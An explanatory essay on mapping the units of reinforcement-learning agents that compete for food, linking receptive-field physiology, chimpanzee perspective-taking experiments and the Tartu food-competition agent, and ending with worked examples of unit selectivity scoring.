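# Finding perspective-taking computations in the individual units of reinforcement-learning networks

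## Units, receptive fields and perspective taking

Perspective taking is the ability to take account of what another individual sees or knows. Psychologists study it in children and other primates, and computer scientists have recently studied simple forms of it in artificial agents, which are programs that act in a simulated world under the control of a neural network. Some of these agents behave as if they know what a rival can see. A neural network consists of many small computing elements called units, and researchers can read every unit's output at every moment. They can therefore study a network as physiologists have long studied the brain, by finding out which elements respond to what and which produce the behaviour. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent on a food-competition task taken from experiments with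 chimpanzees. They proposed, as future work, a search for units whose activity correlates with decisions that require perspective taking.

### Units, layers and reward

A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, a = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where φ is often the function that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Units that operate in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every activation from the previous layer.

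Convolutional layers suit inputs that form a grid, such as an image or the floor plan of a simulated room. A small block of weights, the kernel, slides across the grid and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights each time. A channel is one kernel together with the grid of outputs it produces. If the kernel matches a vertical edge, the channel's output is high wherever there is a vertical edge. Researchers often treat a whole channel as one unit and take its average or peak as the activation, so "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a channel.

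An ordinary unit's activation depends only on the current input. A recurrent unit also receives activations from the previous time step, which gives the network a memory. The most common kind is the long short-term memory unit, or LSTM. It stores a value c and updates it by the rule c_new = f·c_old + i·g, where g is a candidate value computed from the current input and the layer's previous output. The "gates" f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value is kept and how much of the candidate is added. A third gate controls how much of the stored value the unit passes on as its activation. An agent with these units can use a rival's last seen position even after turning away from the rival.

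The weights start out random, and training sets them. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward the agent collects over time. In one common version, the network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action taken a little towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the new situation.

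This procedure adjusts the network using only rewards and penalties, which don't specify what another agent sees. Suppose that food brings a reward when a rival cannot see it and a penalty when the rival can. A unit that indicates "the rival sees the food" may arise because it helps to predict these outcomes. But other weights may earn just as much reward without such a unit, so good behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network has one.

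### Receptive fields

The idea of mapping what a single element responds to comes from the physiology of vision. In the 1930s the American physiologist Keffer Hartline isolated single fibres of a frog's optic nerve and recorded their impulses while a small spot of light moved over the retina. Hartline (1967) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, that a fibre responded only when the spot fell within a patch of about one square millimetre, its receptive field. Some fibres fired for as long as the light was on, some fired when it came on and again when it went off, and others fired only when it dimmed. In this tradition, a receptive field therefore includes both a location and how the fibre responds to light there. The fields overlapped so much that one small area of retina belonged to many fibres of different types.

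Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, applied the method to cells in the brain. They shone a spot one degree wide on one point after another and noted whether the cell's firing rose or fell. In one cell, light suppressed firing along a narrow vertical strip and increased it in the areas on either side. In another, the central strip was excitatory, and a vertical slit of light over it drove the cell strongly, while a horizontal slit through the same centre had no effect. A spot large enough to cover the whole field usually had no effect either, because the excitatory and inhibitory regions cancelled each other. Some cells responded to movement but not to stationary spots. Hubel and Wiesel needed two to nine hours for each of the forty-five cells they studied thoroughly. Their results show that an experimenter who chooses the wrong stimuli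 can mistake a sharply tuned cell for an unresponsive one.

In artificial networks, "receptive field" has two senses. The first depends only on the wiring, so it can be worked out without running the network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the receptive field of an element as everything in earlier layers that may affect its value. A unit with a 2 × 2 kernel has a field of four inputs, and a unit one layer up with the same kernel size has a field of nine. In general, n layers of k × k kernels that move one step at a time give a field n(k − 1) + 1 inputs wide. This definition is of little use for a fully connected layer, where every unit's field is the entire input.

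A unit's receptive field can also mean the inputs that measurably change its activation, and how they change it. This measured field can differ widely from the wired field, which includes every input connected to the unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated how much a small change in each input pixel changes a unit's output. More paths lead to the unit from pixels near the centre of the wired field than from pixels at its edge, so in many cases the influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the wired field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the share of the wired field that has much influence shrinks as the network gets deeper.

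In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured units' receptive fields by hiding small parts of images. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most, hid an 11 × 11 pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in each image, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, the field set by the network's wiring was 195 pixels across, while the measured field averaged 72. They had trained the network only to name scenes, such as bedrooms or art galleries. But when they asked people what the images that most activated each unit had in common, they found that many of the deeper units picked out particular objects, for which the network had never received labels. Researchers looking for units that represent a rival's view hope for a similar result. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because a scene label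 carries far more information than an occasional reward. The people who named the units also saw only the sixty images that activated each unit most, so its weaker responses remain unexplained.

The measured sense of "receptive field" is the useful one for finding perspective-taking computations in individual units. The stimuli are arrangements of agents and objects instead of spots of light.

### Two levels of perspective taking

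Developmental psychologists, following John Flavell, divide visual perspective taking into two levels. *How Does It Look?* (Moll and Meltzoff, 2011) describes Level 1 as judging what another person can and cannot see. A child at this level understands that a barrier hides a toy from somebody else even when the child can see it. Children can do this at about two to two and a half, and some looking-time studies suggest an earlier, implicit form. Level 2 is understanding how the object looks to the other person. In the classic test, a picture of a turtle lies on a table between a child and an adult. Children under four or five do not understand that the turtle they see the right way up is upside down for the adult. The age depends partly on the test. When Moll and Meltzoff used coloured filters and asked children to respond with an action instead of words, three-year-olds usually worked out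 which of two identical white objects looked blue to an adult.

The two levels may also depend on different processes. Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly (2011), in *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults*, showed people a cartoon figure standing across a table from a numeral, so that a 6 for the viewer was a 9 for the figure. People were no slower to report their own view when the figure's view conflicted with it. In earlier Level 1 experiments, people were slower to report their own view when the figure saw fewer dots than they did. People seem to register automatically what somebody else can see, but not how it looks to that person.

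Level 1 perspective taking reduces to the visibility variable, which is whether the other agent can see a given object. In a simulated world, the object is visible if it lies within the other agent's range and angle of view and nothing opaque stands between them. Visibility therefore depends at least on the other agent's position, the direction it faces and the object's position, and none of the three is enough to determine it alone.

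The difficulty of the calculation may depend on the coordinate system. An egocentric code gives positions relative to the perceiving agent's place and heading ("two steps ahead of me, one to the left"), so they change when the agent turns. An allocentric code gives positions on a fixed map ("row four, column seven"). Animals perceive the world egocentrically, but structures such as the hippocampus convert the information into an allocentric form. Labash and colleagues suggest that this conversion might help with perspective taking, which depends on how the other agent is positioned relative to the objects around it, not on the perceiving agent's own position.

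### Chimpanzees competing for food

The artificial task is based on experiments that began with Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, where a person set out two pieces of food. Dominant chimpanzees took almost all the food they could see and reach. In the critical arrangement, one piece was in the open and the other was on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. The subordinate got a short head start, so it had to choose before it could use the dominant's movements as a cue.

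Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the visible one. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, reports that this preference vanished when the experimenters made the barrier transparent, which is evidence against a simple habit of taking food beside a barrier.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then tested whether subordinates took account of what the dominant had seen earlier. This time the food was always behind one of two cloth bags, on the subordinate's side, and the dominant's door was shut when the subordinate chose, so the conditions differed only in what had happened beforehand. In one condition the dominant had not seen the food being hidden. In another it had, but the experimenters then closed its door and moved the food to the other bag. In the matching controls the dominant saw everything. The subordinate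 saw everything in all conditions. Nine subordinates took part, and in both comparisons all eight whose scores differed between conditions got more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. Their performance did not change over four sessions, which counts against gradual learning during the experiment. Subordinates also got more food when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched the hiding with one that had not.

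A third experiment failed because subordinates showed no reliable preference between two hidden pieces when the dominant had seen only one of them being hidden. The researchers attributed this to the changed nature of the competition, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments on the original task. Subordinate chimpanzees again got more of the hidden food than the visible food, but this can happen without perspective taking, because the dominant takes the visible piece and leaves the other. The subordinate's first choice is a better measure, and there they could not reproduce the preference for the hidden piece. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found the preference again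 and attributed the conflicting results to the layout of the room, which may affect how intensely the animals compete. The preference seems real in some settings but fragile.

Chimpanzees that appear to know what others see may have no notion of seeing and may only have learned a rule of behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant chimpanzee has faced. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, find such explanations ad hoc, partly because there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experience needed to learn the rule. This objection does not apply to an artificial agent, which has had that experience from practising one task over thousands of episodes.

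### Present, tuned and used

Call draws on an idea from the psychologist Andrew Whiten that gives researchers something to look for in this dispute. An animal might connect each kind of scene directly to each response. Or many scenes might produce one common internal state, an "intervening variable", which then governs all the responses. With ten kinds of scene and three responses, the direct scheme needs thirty links and the other needs thirteen. Researchers can't easily check which scheme a chimpanzee uses, since it is hard to record from an awake animal's brain during such a contest. In a network, they can inspect every activation. If an agent's choice depends on what its rival sees, they can look for a unit that carries this fact and ask whether finding it would explain the choice.

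Three different claims can hide behind a "yes".

The weakest claim is that the information is *present*, meaning that an observer can recover the visibility variable from a layer's activations. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained afterwards to read the variable from a weighted sum of activations. A probe can succeed even if no single unit represents the variable. Suppose one unit's activation is v + n and another's is v − n, where v is +1 when the rival sees the food and −1 when it does not, and n is an unrelated quantity that ranges from −10 to 10. Either unit alone looks like noise, but their sum is 2v, so a probe can read visibility without error.

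A stronger claim is that a unit is *tuned* to the variable, so that its activation differs reliably between "seen" and "unseen". A receptive-field map can establish this if it varies visibility separately from the cues that usually accompany it. For example, if the rival usually sees the food when it faces west, a unit that responds only to "rival faces west" will look like a visibility unit unless the tests include cases where the rival faces west without seeing the food, or sees the food while facing another direction.

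A unit helps explain the agent's choices only if the network *uses* it. A perfectly tuned unit may have almost no effect on later layers, or other units may duplicate its work. Conversely, silencing a unit that encodes only the rival's position could ruin the agent's choices, even though that unit is not tuned to visibility. Testing whether the network uses a unit requires silencing it, or giving it the value it would have had in a different situation, and then checking whether the choice changes as predicted. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, count the freedom to modify single components among the main attractions of artificial systems for this subject. A unit that passed such a test across many arrangements would be an intervening variable in Whiten's sense, and it would explain the choice at that level. Researchers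 would still need to explain how earlier layers compute its value, and the unit would not be evidence that the agent reconstructs the rival's view or has any idea of what seeing is like.

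## An agent that must judge what its rival can see

The agent that Labash and colleagues trained at the University of Tartu is a good place to look for an intervening variable. Its success depends on one yes-or-no fact, and its network has only about two hundred units between input and output, counting each convolutional channel as one. Aru and Vicente, who both worked on the study, wanted a test of mindreading that, unlike the classic tests for people, does not depend on language. Competition over food gives a learning algorithm something definite to maximise.

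Labash (2017) made an earlier, more ambitious attempt in his master's thesis, *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Solve Perspective-Taking Task*. He put a small wall in the room and let the Dominant walk to any food it saw. The learning agent, the Subordinate, lost 100 points whenever it came within one or two cells of the Dominant. The punishment therefore depended on distance, and what the Dominant saw mattered only because it drew the Dominant to the food. Labash then tested 614 networks on twelve arrangements in which the Dominant stood still, and eleven of the networks passed. His marking was lenient. The network he singled out avoided the food in one arrangement where, by his own description, it should have taken it, and it went round in loops in several others. The 2020 study removed the wall, kept the Dominant still throughout and tied the reward directly to what the Dominant could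 see.

### The room and the rewards

The room is a square grid. At the start of each episode, the Subordinate stands somewhere in the leftmost column, facing east. The Dominant and one item of food occupy different cells of a 5 × 5 area, and the Dominant faces north, south, east or west. Both agents have a long-range, 180-degree field of view, and nothing blocks it.

The Subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating the food if the Dominant cannot see the food, and loses 1,000 points if the Dominant can. It also loses 0.1 points every time step. An episode ends when the Subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so it loses only 10 points by staying away from the food for a whole episode. An agent that is unsure should go for the food if the Dominant probably cannot see it.

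Without barriers, the Dominant sees the food unless the food is behind it. If the Dominant faces east, for example, it sees the food unless the food's column is to the west of its own. In general, food at position p is visible to a Dominant at position q facing in direction d when (p − q)·d ≥ 0, so the direction determines which coordinate matters. Cells exactly level with the Dominant appear to count as visible.

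An agent that used only two of the three facts would make many mistakes. Suppose it knew the Dominant's direction and the food's position, but not the Dominant's position. If the Dominant faces east and the food is in the middle column of the area, the Dominant can see the food from 14 of the 24 cells it could occupy, so the agent's best guess is right 14 times in 24. With the food in each of the five columns, from west to east, the best guess is right in 20, 15, 14, 19 and 24 cases out of 24, or 77% overall. An agent that knew the Dominant's position and direction but not the food's position would also be right 77% of the time, and one that knew both positions but not the direction would be right only 58% of the time.

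A grid of 11 rows allows 26,400 starting states, the product of 25 cells for the Dominant, 24 remaining cells for the food, 4 directions and 11 starting rows for the Subordinate. Agents with allocentric vision were in a grid of 13 rows, for which the same calculation gives 31,200. Labash and colleagues give 32,100, probably because two digits were swapped. Once the Subordinate starts to move, the smaller grid alone allows more than a million states.

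### The network, layer by layer

The input consists of grids of zeros and ones. Separate grids mark the positions of the Dominant, the food and the Subordinate, and a fourth marks every cell in the Subordinate's field of view. The fourth is necessary because the others show nothing outside that field, so without it an empty cell and an unseen cell would look the same.

In the allocentric version, the grids are fixed maps of 13 × 13 cells. In the egocentric version, they show the room relative to the Subordinate and measure 11 × 21 cells, because an 11-cell room can extend up to ten cells to either side of the Subordinate. The egocentric network does not receive the Subordinate's position or heading, which never change from the Subordinate's point of view. Four numbers, one of which is 1, encode the Dominant's direction. In the allocentric version they represent the compass points, and in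 the egocentric version they represent facing the Subordinate, facing the same way as the Subordinate, and facing the Subordinate's left or right.

The grids first pass through one convolutional layer with six channels and 3 × 3 kernels. The network then joins the directions to the list of convolutional outputs. The convolutional units therefore cannot compute visibility, because they do not receive the direction the Dominant faces. At most, they can respond to local arrangements, such as food in the cell next to the Dominant.

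The combined list goes to two fully connected layers of 32 units each. The first is also too early for a single unit to indicate visibility in every arrangement. Each of its units has an activation of the form φ(g + h), where g depends on the positions, h depends on the Dominant's direction, and φ never falls when its input rises. Food to the east of the Dominant is visible when the Dominant faces east and not when it faces west, so the unit needs h(east) to be greater than h(west). Food to the west requires the opposite. No unit can satisfy both conditions, so this layer needs several units to represent visibility. The second fully connected layer is the earliest where one unit could do so in every arrangement.

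A layer of 128 LSTM cells follows. At the start of an episode, the Subordinate has the whole room in view and could immediately work out whether the Dominant can see the food. But it always turns to face the way it moves, so it may later lose sight of the Dominant or the food. The LSTM could store the answer, or it could store the positions and direction and let later layers work out the answer again.

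The output is a score for each of five actions: moving in one of four directions, or staying put. Labash and colleagues used a "dueling" form of Q-learning, where Q is the estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. The network makes two separate estimates, V(s) for how good the current situation s is and A(s, a) for the advantage of action a, and combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′),

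where a′ runs over all the actions. Subtracting the largest advantage means that the best action scores exactly V, and each other action scores less by the amount it falls short. If V is 900 and the advantages of going forward and turning left are 5 and 2, the two actions score 900 and 897. The agent takes the action with the highest score, except for random moves during training, which made up all of its moves at first and a tenth of them by the end. Training lasted 20 million steps.

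Food the rival can't see is worth nearly 1,000 points and food it can see is worth avoiding, so an accurate V must differ greatly between the two cases. But the formula adds the same V to every action's value, so V can't affect which action scores highest. A unit that contributed only to V could therefore track visibility perfectly without influencing any of the agent's choices after training.

### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

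Labash and colleagues first tested the network's judgement separately from its navigation. They removed the LSTM layer, showed the network only the first moment of an episode, and trained it by supervised learning to report whether the Dominant could see the food. They trained on 80% of the starting states, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over twenty sets of initial weights. With allocentric input, accuracy exceeded 90% after four passes through the training examples and was almost perfect after twenty. With egocentric input, it was only about 83% after twenty.

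Much of the gap may arise because the allocentric network had fewer cases to learn, rather than because a fixed map makes perspective taking easier. On a fixed map, the positions of the Dominant and the food do not depend on the Subordinate's starting row. They form only 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements, and each recurs thirteen times with the Subordinate in a different row. If the researchers split the examples at random, almost every arrangement in the test set also occurred in the training set. In egocentric coordinates, the same scene shifts sideways with the starting row, which produces about 11,200 different arrangements. The allocentric network could therefore have done well by memorising arrangements, so its high score is weak evidence that it had learned the general rule.

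The order reversed when the agents had to learn the whole task from rewards. This time the researchers varied the actions as well as the vision. Allocentric actions are moves north, south, east or west, and egocentric actions are moves forward, backward, left or right. Of the four types of agent, only the one with both egocentric vision and egocentric actions learned quickly and came close to the highest possible reward.

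The researchers then tested each trained agent from every possible starting state. The fully egocentric agent took the food in 93.38% of the cases where it was safe to eat and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where it wasn't. The fully allocentric agent scored 78.49% and 95.89%, and the agent with allocentric vision and egocentric actions did about as well. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions took the food in only 32.59% of the safe cases.

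The avoidance scores alone are weak evidence of good judgement, because an agent that never moved would avoid all the forbidden food. Low scores for eating can likewise come from poor navigation instead of poor judgement. The food is visible to the Dominant in about 58% of starting states, so the fully egocentric agent behaved correctly in roughly 97% of all cases and the fully allocentric one in roughly 89%. Both figures are well above the 77% that an agent could achieve using only two of the three relevant facts (the Dominant's position, its direction and the food's position), so both agents must have combined all three.

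Labash and colleagues attribute the reversal to how vision and actions are linked. An agent with egocentric vision and actions can follow the rule "if the food is ahead, go forward". An agent with egocentric vision and compass moves must also know which way it is facing, which its input does not show. Their further claim that agents with allocentric vision must take their own heading into account is true when the actions are egocentric, but a fully allocentric agent can ignore its heading, because a move north takes it north whichever way it faces. The task is more likely hard for it because it must compare its own position with the food's, whereas an egocentric agent's input directly gives the food's position relative to the agent.

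The same mismatch explains why the study's first version reached the opposite conclusion. In their July 2019 preprint, Labash and colleagues reported that agents learned perspective taking more readily from allocentric input. All the agents in those experiments moved by fixed directions, so the egocentric agents had the combination that later did worst. The egocentric agents also had much larger input grids than the allocentric agents, at 21 × 21 cells against 11 × 11. In 2020, the researchers chose the grids to match the two networks in size.

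The preprint also included two easier levels. In the first, the Dominant and the food had fixed places and only the Dominant's direction varied, which gives 44 starting states. In the second, the food's place varied too, which gives 1,056. Both kinds of agent came close to the best possible reward on the first level, where the right choice depends only on the Dominant's direction. A network trained there would not need a visibility unit, since it could get the same reward with a unit that detects whether the Dominant faces up or left.

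### What the layers carry

To find out which layers hold information about whether the Dominant saw the food, Labash and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict this from the activations of each layer in each of the four agents. The probes were reliable for three of the four agents. Accuracy rose through the network, peaked "around the last convolutional layer and the LSTM layer", and fell slightly near the output.

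The wording is puzzling because the network has only one convolutional layer, which does not receive the Dominant's direction. No method can judge more than 58% of the starting states correctly from the positions alone. The phrase may refer to the last fully connected layer before the LSTM, which would fit the argument that this is the earliest layer where a complete visibility unit can appear.

Another possibility is that the probes used moments from later in the episodes. A trained Subordinate walks towards unseen food and keeps away from seen food, so after a few steps its position reveals whether the food was seen. A probe could then succeed on the convolutional layer, or even on the raw input, by detecting what the agent had already decided. This matters for a search for units because the rise in accuracy marks where the network computes visibility under the first explanation, but partly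 reflects the agent's earlier behaviour under the second. Probing only the first time step, or comparing the scores with those of an untrained network, would decide between the two explanations. Neither check would show that the agent uses the information.

### Coordinates, behaviour and minds

Labash and colleagues raise the objection that their agent may have learned a coordinate transformation rather than "true perspective taking". A coordinate transformation converts positions from one frame of reference to another, for example from "two steps ahead of me" to "one step behind the Dominant". They reply that mammal brains also perform these transformations, and that they support basic perspective taking in animals.

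The reply shows that a coordinate transformation can be part of perspective taking, but not that it is enough. Labash and colleagues concede much of the point elsewhere. They do not claim that the agent reconstructs the Dominant's view, and they note that the task does not reward it for doing so. The agent only has to distinguish food in front of the Dominant from food behind it, which does not even require a full transformation giving the food's distance ahead of the Dominant and to its side.

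Labash and colleagues call the agent's ability "level 0" because children and chimpanzees solve Level 1 tasks without such long practice. They define level 0 as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". This definition describes how the agent acquired the behaviour but doesn't specify what happens inside the agent, so two level 0 agents could behave identically even if only one had a unit for visibility.

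Chimpanzee researchers have long disagreed over a similar argument. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk have argued that food-competition experiments cannot exclude the possibility that the animals merely follow a behavioural rule. A subordinate chimpanzee that concludes "the dominant sees the food" must infer this from something observable, such as the direction of the dominant's face, and a rule based on the same cue would produce the same choice.

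The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the problem in 1998. An animal first wears two pairs of goggles that look different from outside, one transparent and one opaque. It then meets others wearing them. It has had no chance to learn a rule from how others behave in the goggles, so if it treats the wearer of the opaque pair as unable to see, it must be drawing on its own experience. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues published a version for great apes that used barriers instead of goggles. The barrier looked opaque from a distance, but some apes had discovered that they could see through it up close. When the apes watched a person behind such a barrier, their eye movements suggested that they used their own experience of it to judge what the person could see and predict how the person would act. This is better evidence than the food competition provides, though it rests on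 where the apes looked and not on a choice with consequences.

The Tartu agent could not pass a test of this kind. The network receives its own field of view as one input and the Dominant's direction as another, and nothing in its training connects the two. At the level of inputs, Povinelli and Vonk's simpler account is correct for this agent, since the right choice is a fixed function of two positions and a direction. It is still an open question whether the network computes "seen or unseen" as an intervening variable.

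Even if a unit carried this value, its responses in this task could not show whether it represented "the Dominant can see the food" or "the food is not behind the Dominant", because the two always agree in a room without barriers. Restoring the wall from Labash's thesis would separate them, since food could then be in front of the Dominant but hidden. The network in the preprint already had an input grid for obstacles, but it stayed empty.

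### The proposal to map units, and what followed

Both versions of the study end with a proposal to examine "the receptive fields of specific neurons" whose activity correlates with perspective-taking decisions. Labash had made a similar suggestion in his thesis, calling it "probably a topic for another thesis".

Correlation with a decision is a loose criterion for choosing units. In this task, a unit that responds to food the Dominant cannot see would meet it, but so would one that tracks expected reward or drives the agent forward, because all three are active when the agent goes for the food and inactive when it stays away. A receptive-field map can help separate them. If the food moves from ahead of the Subordinate to its left, the activity of a unit that drives forward movement should change, while a visibility unit's activity should not, as long as the Dominant's view of the food stays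 the same.

No published study seems to have carried out the proposal. One difficulty is that there are no brain recordings of chimpanzees competing for food, so researchers would have nothing to compare the agent's units with. Aru and Vicente point out that artificial networks have helped to explain vision partly because researchers could compare the networks' layers with recordings from the brain's visual areas.

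Later work on the food-competition task has instead made the behavioural tests harder. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) built the simulated tasks in *Standoff* around controls that Derek Penn and Povinelli had devised to rule out superficial rules. Two treats of different sizes go into boxes and sometimes change places, and the opponent does not always see this happen. The learner must pick the best treat that the opponent will not take. The opponent may know where a treat is, be unaware of it, or hold a false belief about it. The full set contains 47,040 trials.

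Michelson and colleagues used supervised learning to train a network with convolutional and LSTM layers, like the Tartu agent's. It scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial it had trained on, but it did well on other kinds only when the right choice followed the same pattern as in training. This suggests that a high score on the training task, such as the Tartu agent's, does not rule out that the agent learned rules that fail when the opponent's knowledge changes in an unfamiliar way.

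Members of the Tartu group did examine the internals of a recurrent agent, but to study how it comes to anticipate a regular change in its surroundings. In *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Labash, Stelzer and colleagues used the same simulator and again a dueling Q-network with 128 LSTM cells. The agent gathered food by day and lost points for every step it spent away from home at night. Day and night each lasted 20 steps, and the walk home took at least four steps. The agent's input showed whether it was day or night but not how soon night would fall, so the agent had to keep track of time.

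The network could have earned the same reward by counting the steps since sunrise or by keeping an internal rhythm that continues without any signal. To find out which it did, Labash and colleagues ran the agent through four normal days and then held the daylight constant. The LSTM activations kept rising and falling with a period of about 40 steps, and the agent kept leaving the food area on a daily schedule. A counter that restarts at each sunrise would not produce this behaviour. They also repeated the test after each training episode to see how the rhythm developed. In one arbitrarily chosen unit, activity under constant light stayed flat for roughly the first 55 episodes. An oscillation then appeared, with a period of about one day from the start, and grew until it levelled off at about episode 100.

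They also tested how a disturbance shifted the rhythms of the 128 units. They switched the light on for one step during constant darkness, or off during constant light, and measured each unit's shift the following day. Plotting the shift against the time of the pulse gives a curve for each unit, comparable to a receptive-field map. Two networks trained from different random weights produced clearly different curves, although both adjusted to the daylight. A map of one perspective-taking agent might therefore not hold for another with the same design and training.

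All 128 units oscillated at similar frequencies, so the rhythm was spread across the layer rather than confined to a few specialised units. Information about visibility could be spread out in the same way, and a search for single units would then find many weakly tuned ones. The experiments also changed only the daylight, not the units, so they do not show which units the agent needs to get home on time.

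## How the units of this agent could be mapped

Invented units, whose responses are calculated from a formula, can illustrate how a researcher would map the units of the food-competition agent. Results from these units are not findings about the trained agent.

Recording the units' activations would be easy. The agent that Labash and colleagues trained has 198 units up to and including the LSTM layer. Recording each unit once in each of the egocentric agent's 26,400 starting states would give about 5.2 million activations, which an ordinary computer could produce in minutes.

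The complete set of starting states also balances the stimuli, because each food cell occurs equally often with every heading and with the Dominant in each of the other cells. States from later in an episode lack this balance because they result from the Subordinate's choices.

Labash and colleagues trained each type of agent seven times from different random weights, and a researcher should map all seven, because networks trained the same way can develop different mixes of units. In *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* (2025), Wierda, Dora and colleagues trained 200 networks of 150 units each in the same way to judge whether a series of flashes or clicks was faster than a reference rate. Networks that decided quickly had more units selective for both the sense involved and the choice, and fewer silent units, than networks that decided slowly.

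### A worked example

Number the rows of the 5 × 5 area from 0 in the south to 4 in the north, and let "north" be 1 when the Dominant faces north and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one unit in the first fully connected layer has the activation

h = max(0, y_food − y_dom − 4(1 − north)).

When the Dominant faces north, h is the number of rows by which the food lies ahead of it, or zero if the food is level with it or behind. When the Dominant faces any other way, the formula subtracts 4 from the difference between their rows. That difference is at most 4, so h is zero. The unit can compute h from a weighted sum of its inputs. Each food cell's weight is its row number, each Dominant cell's weight is the negative of its row number, the "north" input has a weight of 4, and the constant is −4.

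Three similar units can cover south, east and west. The sum of all four, S, is above zero exactly when the food lies in front of the Dominant. A unit in the second fully connected layer can then compute

u = max(0, 1 − S),

which is 1 when the food is not in front of the Dominant and 0 when it is. This is a complete visibility unit, in the earliest layer where one can exist.

Changing the formula to max(0, y_food − y_dom + 1 − 5(1 − north)) would include the cells level with the Dominant, which the simulator appears to treat as visible. The simpler version counts food as seen only if it is strictly in front of the Dominant, which is true in 1,000 of the 2,400 arrangements of food, Dominant and heading (41.7%). Including the level cells raises this to 58.3%.

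### Scoring selectivity

A selectivity score measures how differently a unit responds to seen and unseen food. A common choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "seen" state activates the unit more than a randomly chosen "unseen" state, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 or 0 means perfect separation. Unit h is active in 250 of the 1,000 seen arrangements and in none of the unseen ones, so its AUC is 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. Unit u's activation is always lower when the Dominant sees the food, so its AUC is 0. Rescaling the score to 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives 0.25 for h and 1 for u.

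Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about visibility. The initial uncertainty is 0.98 bits, of which unit u removes all and unit h removes 0.14 bits. Mutual information can also detect units that the AUC misses, such as one whose activation is medium for seen food and either very high or very low for unseen food.

Other scores can mislead. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses an index that takes a unit's average activation for its preferred class, subtracts its average for all other classes, and divides the result by the sum of the two averages. Unit h would get the highest possible score, 1, because it never responds to unseen food, even though it is also silent in three quarters of the seen arrangements.

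*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. One unit looked like a detector of monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed one. It scored 0.92 on the index that Morcos and colleagues used. However, those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 monarch images, and 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images that passed showed something else. That figure is so high partly because monarchs were rare among the 721,536 images. In this agent's task, seen and unseen food are about equally common, so false alarms would not outnumber hits so heavily, but a unit could still miss most of the states in which the food is seen.

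Even a good score does not identify what a unit computes. A unit could respond whenever the food and the Dominant share a row or column, regardless of the Dominant's heading. Food in line with the Dominant is in front of it for one heading in four, and other food for two in four. This unit's rescaled score would therefore be 0.23, almost the same as h's 0.25, although only h is part of the visibility calculation. Sensitivity to the distance between food and Dominant would raise a unit's score for the same reason, because food in the nearest cells is always in line.

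Researchers usually test whether a score could be due to chance by shuffling the labels "seen" and "unseen" among the states and recomputing the score many times. The p-value is the number of shuffles that gave a higher score than the real labels, plus one, divided by the total number of shuffles plus one. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* applies this formula to neurons in monkeys, with 1,000 shuffles for each neuron.

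With 198 units and a threshold of 5%, about ten units would pass by chance. The strictest correction divides the threshold by the number of units, which gives 0.00025 and requires about 4,000 shuffles. A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of chance results among the units that pass. *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions* uses this milder correction for recordings from many neurons.

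The shuffling must account for the dependence between states. Each arrangement of food, Dominant and heading occurs eleven times, with the Subordinate in a different row each time. A unit that ignores the Subordinate's row responds the same way all eleven times, so shuffling the states individually would make the evidence look eleven times larger than it is. Researchers should therefore give all eleven states the same label in each shuffle. In recordings from later in an episode, they should likewise shuffle whole episodes rather than single time steps.

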